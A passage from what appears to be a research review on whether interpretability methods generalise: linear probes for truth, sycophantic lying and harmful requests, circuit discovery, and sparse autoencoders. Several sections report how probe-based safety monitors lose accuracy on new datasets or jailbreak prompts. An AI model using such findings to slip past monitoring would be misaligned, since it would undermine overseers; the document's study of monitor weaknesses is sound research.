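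Testing the second explanation requires labelled data from the new domain. If a probe trained on that data does well, the information is present, as it was for lists of five cities. Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their domains together. It did about as well in each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain, so they conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the single-domain probes had failed to find it.

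This conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because the joint probe was tested on new examples from domains in its own training data. Each activation has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe could combine several narrow features that each work in one domain. Training on all domains except one, then testing on the one left out, would better test whether the direction is general. Ying and colleagues report a partial version of this test, in which probes trained on four truth types had an AUC of 0.62 on sycophantic lying in the chat model and 0.74 in the base model, before chat training. They conclude that chat training moves the model's representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood. The lower AUC would then be due to a change in the network rather than a cue in the text.

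General and narrow representations can also coexist. After Ying and colleagues removed the general directions, probes could still separate true from false within a single domain but were close to chance in the others. Steering the model along these narrow directions raised its confidence in correct answers, while steering along the general one slightly lowered it. A direction that works on every dataset is therefore not necessarily the one the network relies on.

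Comparing the directions of two probes can help explain a failure to transfer, but the usual measure, cosine similarity, is unreliable. For probes trained on two different domains, it predicted transfer with an R² of 0.56. When Ying and colleagues gave more weight to directions in which the test activations vary, R² rose to 0.98. The weighted measure can't replace a test on the new domain, because calculating it requires a probe trained on that domain.

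A probe's score can also drop because the new data contain less information about the property. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies. The input gave each study's result and sampling error, but the networks had to estimate how much the true effects differed between studies. Probes then predicted the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on both the sampling errors and the differences between true effects. Their R² fell from 0.64 on familiar data to 0.40 on data where sampling error mattered more. The ceiling, which is the best possible score from the full input, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. By the formula above, the probes recovered 78 per cent of the available improvement before the shift and 82 per cent after it, so their lower score wasn't a sign of a worse representation. Garg could calculate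 the ceiling exactly only because the data were artificial.

### A new network in place of a new dataset

Developers regularly replace the model that a probe was trained on. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a version trained further on text written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

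The training prompts came from XSTest, whose 450 prompts use the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos always tested on prompt types absent from training. The base probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, and moving them to a successor changed the AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. The best text-only classifier scored 0.728, so the probes used more than the wording.

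The probes transferred even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A linear probe's output doesn't change when the activation moves at right angles to the probe's weights. Under a simple model of the two classes, a probe would keep 87 per cent of the separation available in the successor after a rotation of 30 degrees. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, where the rotations were 30 to 35 degrees, the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent.

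The probes' performance fell more on a new dataset than on a new network. On the base models, their AUC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 on prompts from OR-Bench, another benchmark, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign requests that sound harmful. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in the new data. Moving the probes to the successor models changed their AUC on these prompts by between −0.015 and +0.053. An auditor who tested the probes only on a new network, and not on new data, would therefore have missed most of the problem.

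*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved ordinary linear probes between two unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same size. On trivia questions, the transferred probes' average AUC was 0.480, compared with 0.966 for probes used on the model they were trained on. Expressing both models' activations relative to 300 shared reference examples raised the transferred probes' average AUC to 0.940. The two models evidently hold similar information in different coordinates, so the ordinary probes' failure to transfer doesn't show that they had memorised their training data.

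## Does a circuit found on one prompt template explain others?

Researchers identify a circuit using a sample of prompts, often from a few templates. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) notes that they then typically analyse the circuit only on the prompt format they used to find it. That analysis can't show whether the network does the task the same way when the wording changes.

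### Choosing edges is a kind of fitting

Circuit discovery treats the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, which process each token position separately, and an edge connects two nodes if one reads the other's output. GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges and Llama-3.1-8B about a million. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe a common workflow, which in outline is:

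1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer, for example by changing a name.
2. Run the network on the original prompt, but give one edge the value it has on the corrupted prompt. The edge's score is the resulting change in the network's preference for the right answer.
3. Average each edge's scores over all the prompts.
4. Keep the smallest set of top-scoring edges that reaches a chosen level of faithfulness, generally at least 80 per cent, on held-out prompts.

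The usual measure of preference is the logit difference, m. This is the network's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one, before it turns scores into probabilities. Measuring step 2 exactly takes a separate run for every edge and prompt, so many researchers use an approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP):

s(e) ≈ (a′ₑ − aₑ) · ∂m/∂aₑ

Here aₑ is the edge's activation on the original prompt, a′ₑ is its activation on the corrupted one, and the last term is the gradient of m. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

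Faithfulness compares the circuit C with the full network G:

f(C) = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(G) − m(∅) ]

The researcher computes m(C) by giving every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value, and m(∅) by giving every edge its corrupted value. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the network, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. The ratio can exceed 1, and a circuit that outperforms the network is also unfaithful. The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark applies this formula to circuits of several sizes. One of its scores rewards a high ratio and another measures the distance from 1, so only the second penalises a circuit for outperforming the network.

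The ratio is unreliable when the network itself barely prefers the right answer, because the denominator is then close to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give an example in which the ratio's distance from 1 was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 for a larger circuit. They found that such extreme values on single prompts usually come from dividing by a number near zero, not from missing edges.

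Rai and colleagues ranked edges on 600 prompts and kept the top 5 per cent, which for Llama-3.1-8B is about 50,000 edges out of a million. Testing the circuit on new prompts from the same templates can reveal edges that were selected by chance, but not edges that matter only for those templates or missing edges that other templates need.

### The indirect object circuit when both names repeat

The 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small fall into seven groups. In a prompt where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, duplicate-token heads attend from the second "Kristi" to the first. Previous-token heads pass information about each word to the next, and induction heads use it to detect the repetition in a second way. S-inhibition heads (S for subject, here Kristi) carry the result to the end of the prompt and make the name-mover heads attend less to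 "Kristi", so the name movers copy "Juana" to the output. The other two groups are backup name movers and negative name movers, and the negative ones make "Juana" less likely.

This algorithm needs exactly one name to occur twice. Wang and colleagues tried prompts that broke this condition and found that the network did worse on them, but they didn't run the circuit on those prompts. Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit on prompts of this kind. They started with prompts in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to Mary, and inserted "Mary was happy" so that both names occurred twice. In a second variant they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary, the right answer, occurred three times. Removing repeated names leaves nobody in either variant, and removing the most repeated name in the second leaves John, the wrong answer.

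The table gives average logit differences over 200 prompts of each kind. Nainani and colleagues calculated faithfulness by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the network's.

| Prompts | Network | Original circuit | Faithfulness | Circuit found on these prompts | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong name repeats | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | Same as original | 0.90 |
| Both names occur twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
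| Right name occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The network still scored the right name above the wrong one, but by a smaller margin. The circuit should have failed, yet its performance barely dropped and was better than the network's. A small denominator in the circuit-to-network ratio doesn't explain this, because the gap between the two also grew, from 0.37 to 1.95 logits.

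This happens because researchers run a circuit by replacing every path outside it with an average. In the original circuit, only the second occurrence of the wrong name has a path into the duplicate-token and induction heads, because no other word had much effect there on the original prompts. When both names repeat, the second "Mary" also reaches these heads in the full network. The circuit lacks that path, so its heads can detect only that "John" is a repeat. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label for the subject's second occurrence. In effect, the list of edges supplies the answer. Testing with new names and objects, or with new templates in which only one name repeats, couldn't have exposed the error.

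Nainani and colleagues found the same 26 heads when they searched for circuits on the new prompts. The original circuit has 110 edges, and the new ones add 10 and 20, all from the extra occurrences of "Mary". They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is a fair conclusion about the heads, but the three-step algorithm doesn't generalise, because it can't choose between two repeated names. The network did better when the right name came first, and one early head attends mostly to whichever name came first. They suspect that this head helps determine which name is suppressed, but left the details to later work.

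### Statistical tests on the original prompts

A circuit may also fall short on the kind of prompts used to find it. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three common claims about circuits into statistical tests. If a circuit is equivalent to the network, each should outscore the other on about half of the prompts, and they allowed 40 to 60 per cent. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the rest of the network should produce scores that are statistically independent of the full network's. And if the circuit is minimal, removing any of its edges should do more damage than removing a useless edge, which they obtained by adding random paths to the circuit.

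The indirect object circuit failed all three tests, as did a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a range of years with a later year. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences in a toy model passed the tests of independence and minimality. Two networks that other researchers had built from a known program passed all three, which suggests that the tests work. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from the indirect object circuit, and about half from the circuit for years, with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits are still far from arbitrary, because they were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges.

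The equivalence test is strict, since a circuit that scores slightly below the network on nearly every prompt will fail. But a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't contradict the claim, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often bad circuits pass. They also kept each circuit's original experimental set-up, so a pass would not have shown that the circuit worked on other templates. A simple extension would be to run the equivalence test on prompts in which both names repeat, which could detect a circuit that beats the network too often.

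### Resampling, paraphrases and settings

Researchers usually report a single circuit for a task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search for a circuit many times, with small changes. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks involving indirect objects, years, and matching a verb to a singular or plural noun. Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the network's.

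| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from one dataset, with repeats | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than individual edges are to sampling. But a new dataset adds sampling noise too, so it's odd that circuits overlap more across new datasets than across resamples of a single dataset. The paraphrase row also leaves out the verb task. The table therefore shows that resampling alone can change a circuit considerably, but it doesn't cleanly compare the effects of sampling and wording.

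Part of the instability comes from variation in edge scores between prompts. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of edges on single prompts and found that the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 1,000 prompts would reduce even a standard deviation equal to the mean to a standard error of about 3 per cent of the mean. But circuit discovery also applies a cut-off, so a tiny change in the score of an edge near it can add that edge to the circuit or remove it.

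The circuit also depended on the method's settings. For the task about years, seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave circuits whose overlap with the most typical one ranged from 0.086 to 1. Six of the seven had errors of 0.19 or 0.20, so faithfulness gave little reason to prefer one of those six over another. For indirect objects, the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the network on 69 to 82 per cent of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about how stable a working circuit would be. A single edge also changes the overlap of such small circuits a lot. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of only 5/7, or 0.71.

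Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Twelve circuits in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, had overlaps between 0.80 and 0.92 across three random seeds, but these circuits were made up of nodes, not edges. All twelve recovered at least 91 per cent of the network's behaviour when the researchers replaced the values of the excluded parts with those from a corrupted prompt. When they set those values to zero instead, the figure ranged from 24 to 100 per cent. How much behaviour a stable circuit recovers can therefore depend heavily on what replaces the rest of the network.

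### Other templates, other variants

Wu, Tonin and Cevher separated the effect of sampling from the effect of wording. They improved the edge scoring by taking the gradient at each step between the two prompts and weighting it by the change in the edge's activation during that step. With this method, circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, but circuits still differed between templates. When they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also varied with the template on the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

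They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in unlimited ways. But their own result also allows a milder conclusion, that a modest number of circuits might cover most phrasings if many templates share two circuits. Low overlap between circuits also doesn't prove that a circuit fails on other templates, since different sets of edges can sometimes produce the same output.

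Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits work on other variants of a task. They varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and ran it on the others. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise in the test prompts could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B had to recall which object was in a given box. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Edge overlap between circuits predicted transfer poorly, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

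A circuit found on many templates at once may combine several mechanisms, even if it is faithful on every template. Rai and colleagues show this happening with two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, addition and a task about boxes. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the boxes task, and the boxes circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. But 15 per cent of its edges came only from the addition circuit and 55 per cent only from the boxes circuit, so it was largely a combination of two separate circuits.

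New inputs can also change what a component does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) to support the claim that circuits often fail to generalise. The cited study supports a narrower claim, because it examines attention heads in small networks rather than circuits found by a discovery method. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 networks to classify strings of parentheses, using data on which two rules agree: the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or the brackets nest properly. They then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, but accuracy on strings where the rules disagree often changed substantially. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. A quarter of the heads of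 one type also switched to attending to the opposite kind of token on the new strings. A circuit search on familiar strings could therefore discard heads that matter a great deal on unfamiliar ones.

### Noise in the method or several mechanisms in the network?

If two subsets of a task give different circuits, the search may be noisy, or the network may really process them differently. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats the difference as information about the network. Sun avoids the cut-off by using a soft circuit, which keeps the score of every edge:

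c(e) = 𝔼[ L(network without e) − L(network) ],

where L is a measure of performance and 𝔼 is the average over the prompts in a subset. The similarity of two subsets s and s′ is the rank correlation ρ(c_s, c_s′), which is 1 if both put the edges in the same order of importance. A network is ε-circuit stable on a task if the average correlation between subsets exceeds ε for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers. Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if their correlation is at least α.

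In the arithmetic case study, Gemma-2-2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. At a threshold of α = 0.6, these fell into roughly five families, including one in which the first number is longer and one in which the second is. A network that used the fact that a + b equals b + a would not need this distinction. Accuracy also changed with the order of the numbers, in some cases by more than 20 per cent. The number of families depends on the threshold, and at α = 0.4 there is only one. But random error in the scores would be unlikely to sort the problems so neatly by length.

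The Boolean case study used Phi-1.5 and expressions built from "True", "False" and logical operators. In expressions whose only operator is "not", extra parentheses never change the answer, but the network used significantly different soft circuits with and without them, and adding them lowered its performance by 40 per cent. The circuits also differed for expressions with both "not" and "and", where parentheses can matter, but performance was much steadier. Sun counts the first difference as a failure to generalise and the second as appropriate. Judging whether low stability is a defect therefore requires knowing which differences between prompts should matter.

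To tell a real difference between templates from noise in the circuit search, a researcher has to compare the variation between templates with the variation within one. They can build circuits from random halves of each template's prompts, as the study of language models that grade text did with its prompts, and measure the overlap within and between templates, using the same number of prompts each time. Suppose circuits from two halves of one template overlap by 0.85. If circuits from different templates also overlap by about 0.85, there is no sign of separate circuits, but if they overlap by 0.30, the wording makes a difference that sampling can't explain. If circuits from the same template overlap by only 0.35, the method is too noisy to tell.

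Wu, Tonin and Cevher found near-zero overlap between groups of templates and substantial overlap within each group, which fits the pattern of a real difference. Sun makes a related comparison in the Boolean study by shuffling soft circuits between the expressions with and without parentheses. Rai and colleagues' noise threshold is less complete because it comes from resampling the test prompts, which doesn't show how much a circuit would change if they repeated the search on another 600 prompts of the same variant.

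Comparing circuits from random halves of a template's prompts can't reveal an error that affects every prompt, such as a gradient approximation that always underestimates the effect of the same edge. Measuring the exact effects of the edges on which the two templates' circuits differ would check for this. The researcher can then test each circuit on the other template. If the network has a separate mechanism for each template, each circuit should do worse on the other template than a circuit found on one half of its own template does on the other half.

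Rai and colleagues also tried to find the mechanisms without labels, by grouping prompts with similar edge scores and comparing these groups with random ones. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction, the method largely separated the variants. In four of those pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, while random groups produced the same clear split in two. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more structured than random ones.

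## What should be held out when testing a sparse dictionary?

A circuit search starts with prompts for one task, whereas researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on general text and only afterwards look for the concepts that interest them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, by minimising

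L = 𝔼[ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ ], where ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. The second is a sparsity penalty on the strengths fᵢ of the latents, so a larger λ gives sparser but less accurate reconstructions. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of a latent's direction, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. Another common design, the TopK SAE, keeps only the k strongest latents for each activation instead of using a sparsity penalty.

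This loss has no term for concepts. Researchers use different data to choose latents for a concept and to describe those latents, so each step needs its own held-out data.

| What is fitted | Data it is fitted to | Held-out data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary | Hundreds of millions of tokens of text | Text from other sources, and new combinations of familiar concepts |
| The choice of latents for a concept | Up to a few thousand labelled examples | Labelled examples from other datasets |
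| The description of a latent | Passages on which the latent is active | Passages with weak activity or none, including near misses, and other corpora |

### Reconstruction of fresh text

The usual test of a dictionary is how well it reconstructs activations on text it wasn't trained on. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) is typical. It measures reconstruction error for GPT-2 small on two standard corpora, and how much the model's predictions deteriorate when the reconstructions replace the real activations. Many researchers report the share of variance explained,

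1 − 𝔼‖h − ĥ‖² / 𝔼‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation.

Ordinary overfitting is a small risk here. Templeton and colleagues went through their training data only once, so they computed the loss on each batch of activations before the SAE had trained on it. The training loss was therefore close to a held-out loss, and testing on fresh text from the same corpus should add little.

A high score on fresh text can still be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined models in which a few huge values put most of the variance along a single direction. If that direction has a share w of the variance, the unexplained share is

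u = w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂,

where u₁ is the unexplained share along the direction and u₂ the unexplained share of everything else. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so u₁ is close to zero and u is smaller than u₂ by a factor of about 1/(1 − w). For Qwen2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. New text doesn't reveal this, because the same direction dominates there too.

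A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the SAE has found the concepts behind the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, all four types explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43 per cent. The SAEs mostly found the most common directions, which also contribute most to a reconstruction score averaged over new data from the same source.

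Concepts that always occur together cause a different problem. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A researcher can test whether a dictionary separates concepts by holding out some combinations of them. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, illustrate such a split with three concepts. The first and second occur together in training, as do the second and third, but the first and third occur together only in the test.

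In experiments with known concepts, SAEs failed on the new combinations. The fault could have been in the directions or in the encoder, which computes the strengths. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with an algorithm that works out the strengths afresh for each input. The algorithm recovered the concepts almost perfectly with the true directions but still fell short with the SAE's, which showed that the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

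Dictionaries with similar scores can also contain different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that just 30 per cent of the latents recurred. The latents whose removal most damaged GPT-2's predictions were even less stable. Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE, because each SAE represented the dominant direction with a different set of latents. In the models with this problem, removing that direction before training the SAEs raised the share of top-50 latents with a match to between 73 and 99.5 per cent.

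### Narrow data and new sources

A sparse dictionary can reconstruct the activations from any sufficiently narrow set of inputs well. If all the inputs produce the same activation, one latent pointing along it is enough. A thousand different activations need at most a thousand latents, with one active at a time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench* that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory reconstruct everything this way and provide no insight. Such a dictionary is another lookup table, and its explanations would fail on any input without an entry.

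One response is to require an SAE to reconstruct activations well over the network's whole range of inputs. This assumes that the network reuses general mechanisms across tasks. If its abilities come instead from a vast collection of narrow heuristics, a dictionary trained on one domain may describe that domain correctly but no others. Researchers haven't settled which account better fits large models.

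In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) measured how much the training text matters. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One used the Pile, which they treat as web text, and the other used conversations with chatbots. The table shows the percentage of variance each SAE explained.

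| SAE trained on | Tested on conversations | Tested on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| Web text | 75.4 | 80.8 |

Each SAE lost about six points on the other's data. The difference was much larger for refusal of harmful requests. Earlier research had found a direction associated with refusal, which is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to approximate this direction better than a single latent from the conversation SAE did. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text to justify using one of the SAE's limited latents on them. An average over all activations hides this sort of gap, even when it is measured on new text.

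They also trained SAEs on the base model. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text. The choice of text therefore mattered more than the choice of model, though they trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, and used a small model.

Templeton and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a much larger change of data. They trained their SAEs only on text, but a latent that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of it. A latent that only detected the words "Golden Gate" couldn't have done this. Many other latents each responded to a single concept in several languages. However, the researchers chose the first four latents they examined, including the bridge latent, because their meanings were straightforward, so these four don't show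 how often latents transfer to images. About 65 per cent of the 34 million latents in their largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a held-out sample of that size can't test them.

### Finding the latents for a concept

To find latents for a concept, researchers commonly compare the average strength of each latent on positive and negative examples:

Δᵢ = | average of fᵢ on positive examples − average of fᵢ on negative examples |

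They keep the k latents with the largest differences and train a probe on them. Even a probe on one latent can overfit, because that latent is chosen from so many. Suppose that none of 131,000 latents had anything to do with the concept and that each classified examples independently at random. The best would get about 34 of 40 balanced examples right, or 85 per cent, but only about 55 per cent of 2,000. Testing on fresh examples from the same dataset would reveal such chance matches, but a latent may also track a cue that recurs throughout the dataset, which the fresh examples would share.

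In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such a cue in a collection of human and ChatGPT text. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation: the ChatGPT passages more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe also responded to punctuation.

Their main experiment compared probes on latents with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using Gemma-2-9B. For most comparisons, they used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with latent-based probes among the candidates and once without, and then compared the test scores. With plenty of balanced data, a latent-based probe scored best on validation data for 14 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test score.

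Kantamneni and colleagues had expected latents to help more under difficult conditions:

- **Little data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** from 5 to 95 per cent positive examples.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Distribution shift:** eight tasks with 300 altered test examples each, such as translations, harder versions of a task, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

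Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes built on sparse autoencoder latents help when data are scarce, classes are imbalanced, labels are noisy or the distribution shifts. Latents gave no meaningful improvement in the first three settings. Under distribution shift, validation data from the original source are a poor guide to choosing a probe, so they compared one fixed latent-based probe with logistic regression on the raw activations. Logistic regression generalised better overall.

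One SAE latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was only 0.64. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English and completely inactive on the French. It tracked an English expression rather than the concept of a living room, and testing it on new English sentences would not have revealed the difference. The multilingual latents in Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that not every SAE has this limitation.

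The researchers also considered whether their probes were relying on irrelevant latents. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance, then kept only the most relevant. On two of three tasks, this raised the AUC under shift by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. Removing latents that seemed irrelevant therefore wasn't enough, because relevant ones also failed to transfer.

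A stronger baseline also changed the results. Latents won on 2.2 per cent of tasks when judged by their strength at the last token, and on 19.6 per cent when judged by their highest strength over all tokens. The latter share fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also use all tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post.

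### Harmful requests and unanswerable questions

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test of distribution shift in 2025. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent, including in prompts that used jailbreaks. The held-out data differed from the training data in several ways at once.

| | Training | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench, a dataset of prompts that only seem toxic, and internal chat data |
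| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and a computer-generated suffix | Two other prompts |
| Harmless tasks involving harmful text | Count the words; ignore one instruction | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |

Smith and colleagues used 4,046 training examples and 3,850 examples from a shifted distribution. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the shifted data. Single latents didn't fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents were close to perfect on new examples from the training distribution, but did noticeably worse on the shifted data. Smith and colleagues had predicted that the latent probes would generalise better than the linear probe, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental cues.

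Part of the loss came from the dictionary, not the choice of latents. The researchers found that linear probes trained on the SAE's complete reconstructions scored lower than probes trained on the original activations. The gap was 0.0018 on new examples from the training distribution but 0.048, about 27 times as large, on the shifted data. Training the SAE further on conversations reduced the gap on shifted data only to 0.039. If the researchers had tested only on familiar data, the SAE would therefore have appeared to discard almost nothing important.

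The comparison may slightly favour the ordinary probes. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main experiment. Without the SAE, these differences might have stayed in the data, and the ordinary probe might have relied on them and transferred less well.

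Ordinary probes don't always transfer better. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. They searched 131,000 latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them. On new SQuAD questions, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for linear probes. They then tested both, without changing the choice of latents, on four other kinds of question:

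- **Similar passages:** a few of the latents matched the linear probe.
- **Equations with missing values:** several latents and the probe did well at layer 31, but much worse at layer 20.
- **Questions about celebrities and unknown people:** a few latents did fairly well at layer 31, while the linear probe did badly.
- **Yes-or-no questions about a passage:** the latents did badly.

Layer 20 contained latents that worked well on three of these datasets, but the SQuAD search hadn't found them. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual search can fail even when suitable latents exist. They identified these other latents using labels from the datasets on which the latents worked, so this conclusion needs some care. A latent that works on equations may track a quirk of the equations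 rather than answerability. Leave-one-dataset-out testing would check for this.

### The test data in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues combined eight tests and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. One is the RAVEL test of changing one attribute of a city while preserving the others. In several of the tests, they select latents on one kind of data and test them on another. In the unlearning test, for example, they choose latents that are active on biology texts but not on Wikipedia articles, suppress them, and check whether the model gets worse at multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology while keeping its other knowledge. Suppressing latents that track only the style of biology papers should have little effect on the model's answers to these questions.

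Another test starts with a classifier that has learned to use a person's gender as a clue to their profession. The researchers remove a few latents associated with gender and measure whether the classifier predicts profession more accurately. An improvement can appear only on examples where gender is a misleading clue, so a random split of the biased training data couldn't detect it.

A third test checks for absorption, in which a general latent fails on particular cases because more specific latents activate instead. A latent for words beginning with S might respond to 95 per cent of them and miss the rest. The sparsity penalty encourages this, since it is smaller when only the specific latent activates than when both do. On a random split, the latent would look 95 per cent accurate. Scoring each word separately would show that it misses the same words every time.

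SAEs that reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity don't reliably do better on these tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn latents at several levels of generality, scored slightly worse on the traditional measures but much better at separating concepts.

### Descriptions that hold on one corpus

A description can be wrong even when the latent is useful. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, one latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Researchers usually generate a description by giving a language model the passages on which a latent is most active and asking what they have in common, so the description depends on which corpus the passages came from.

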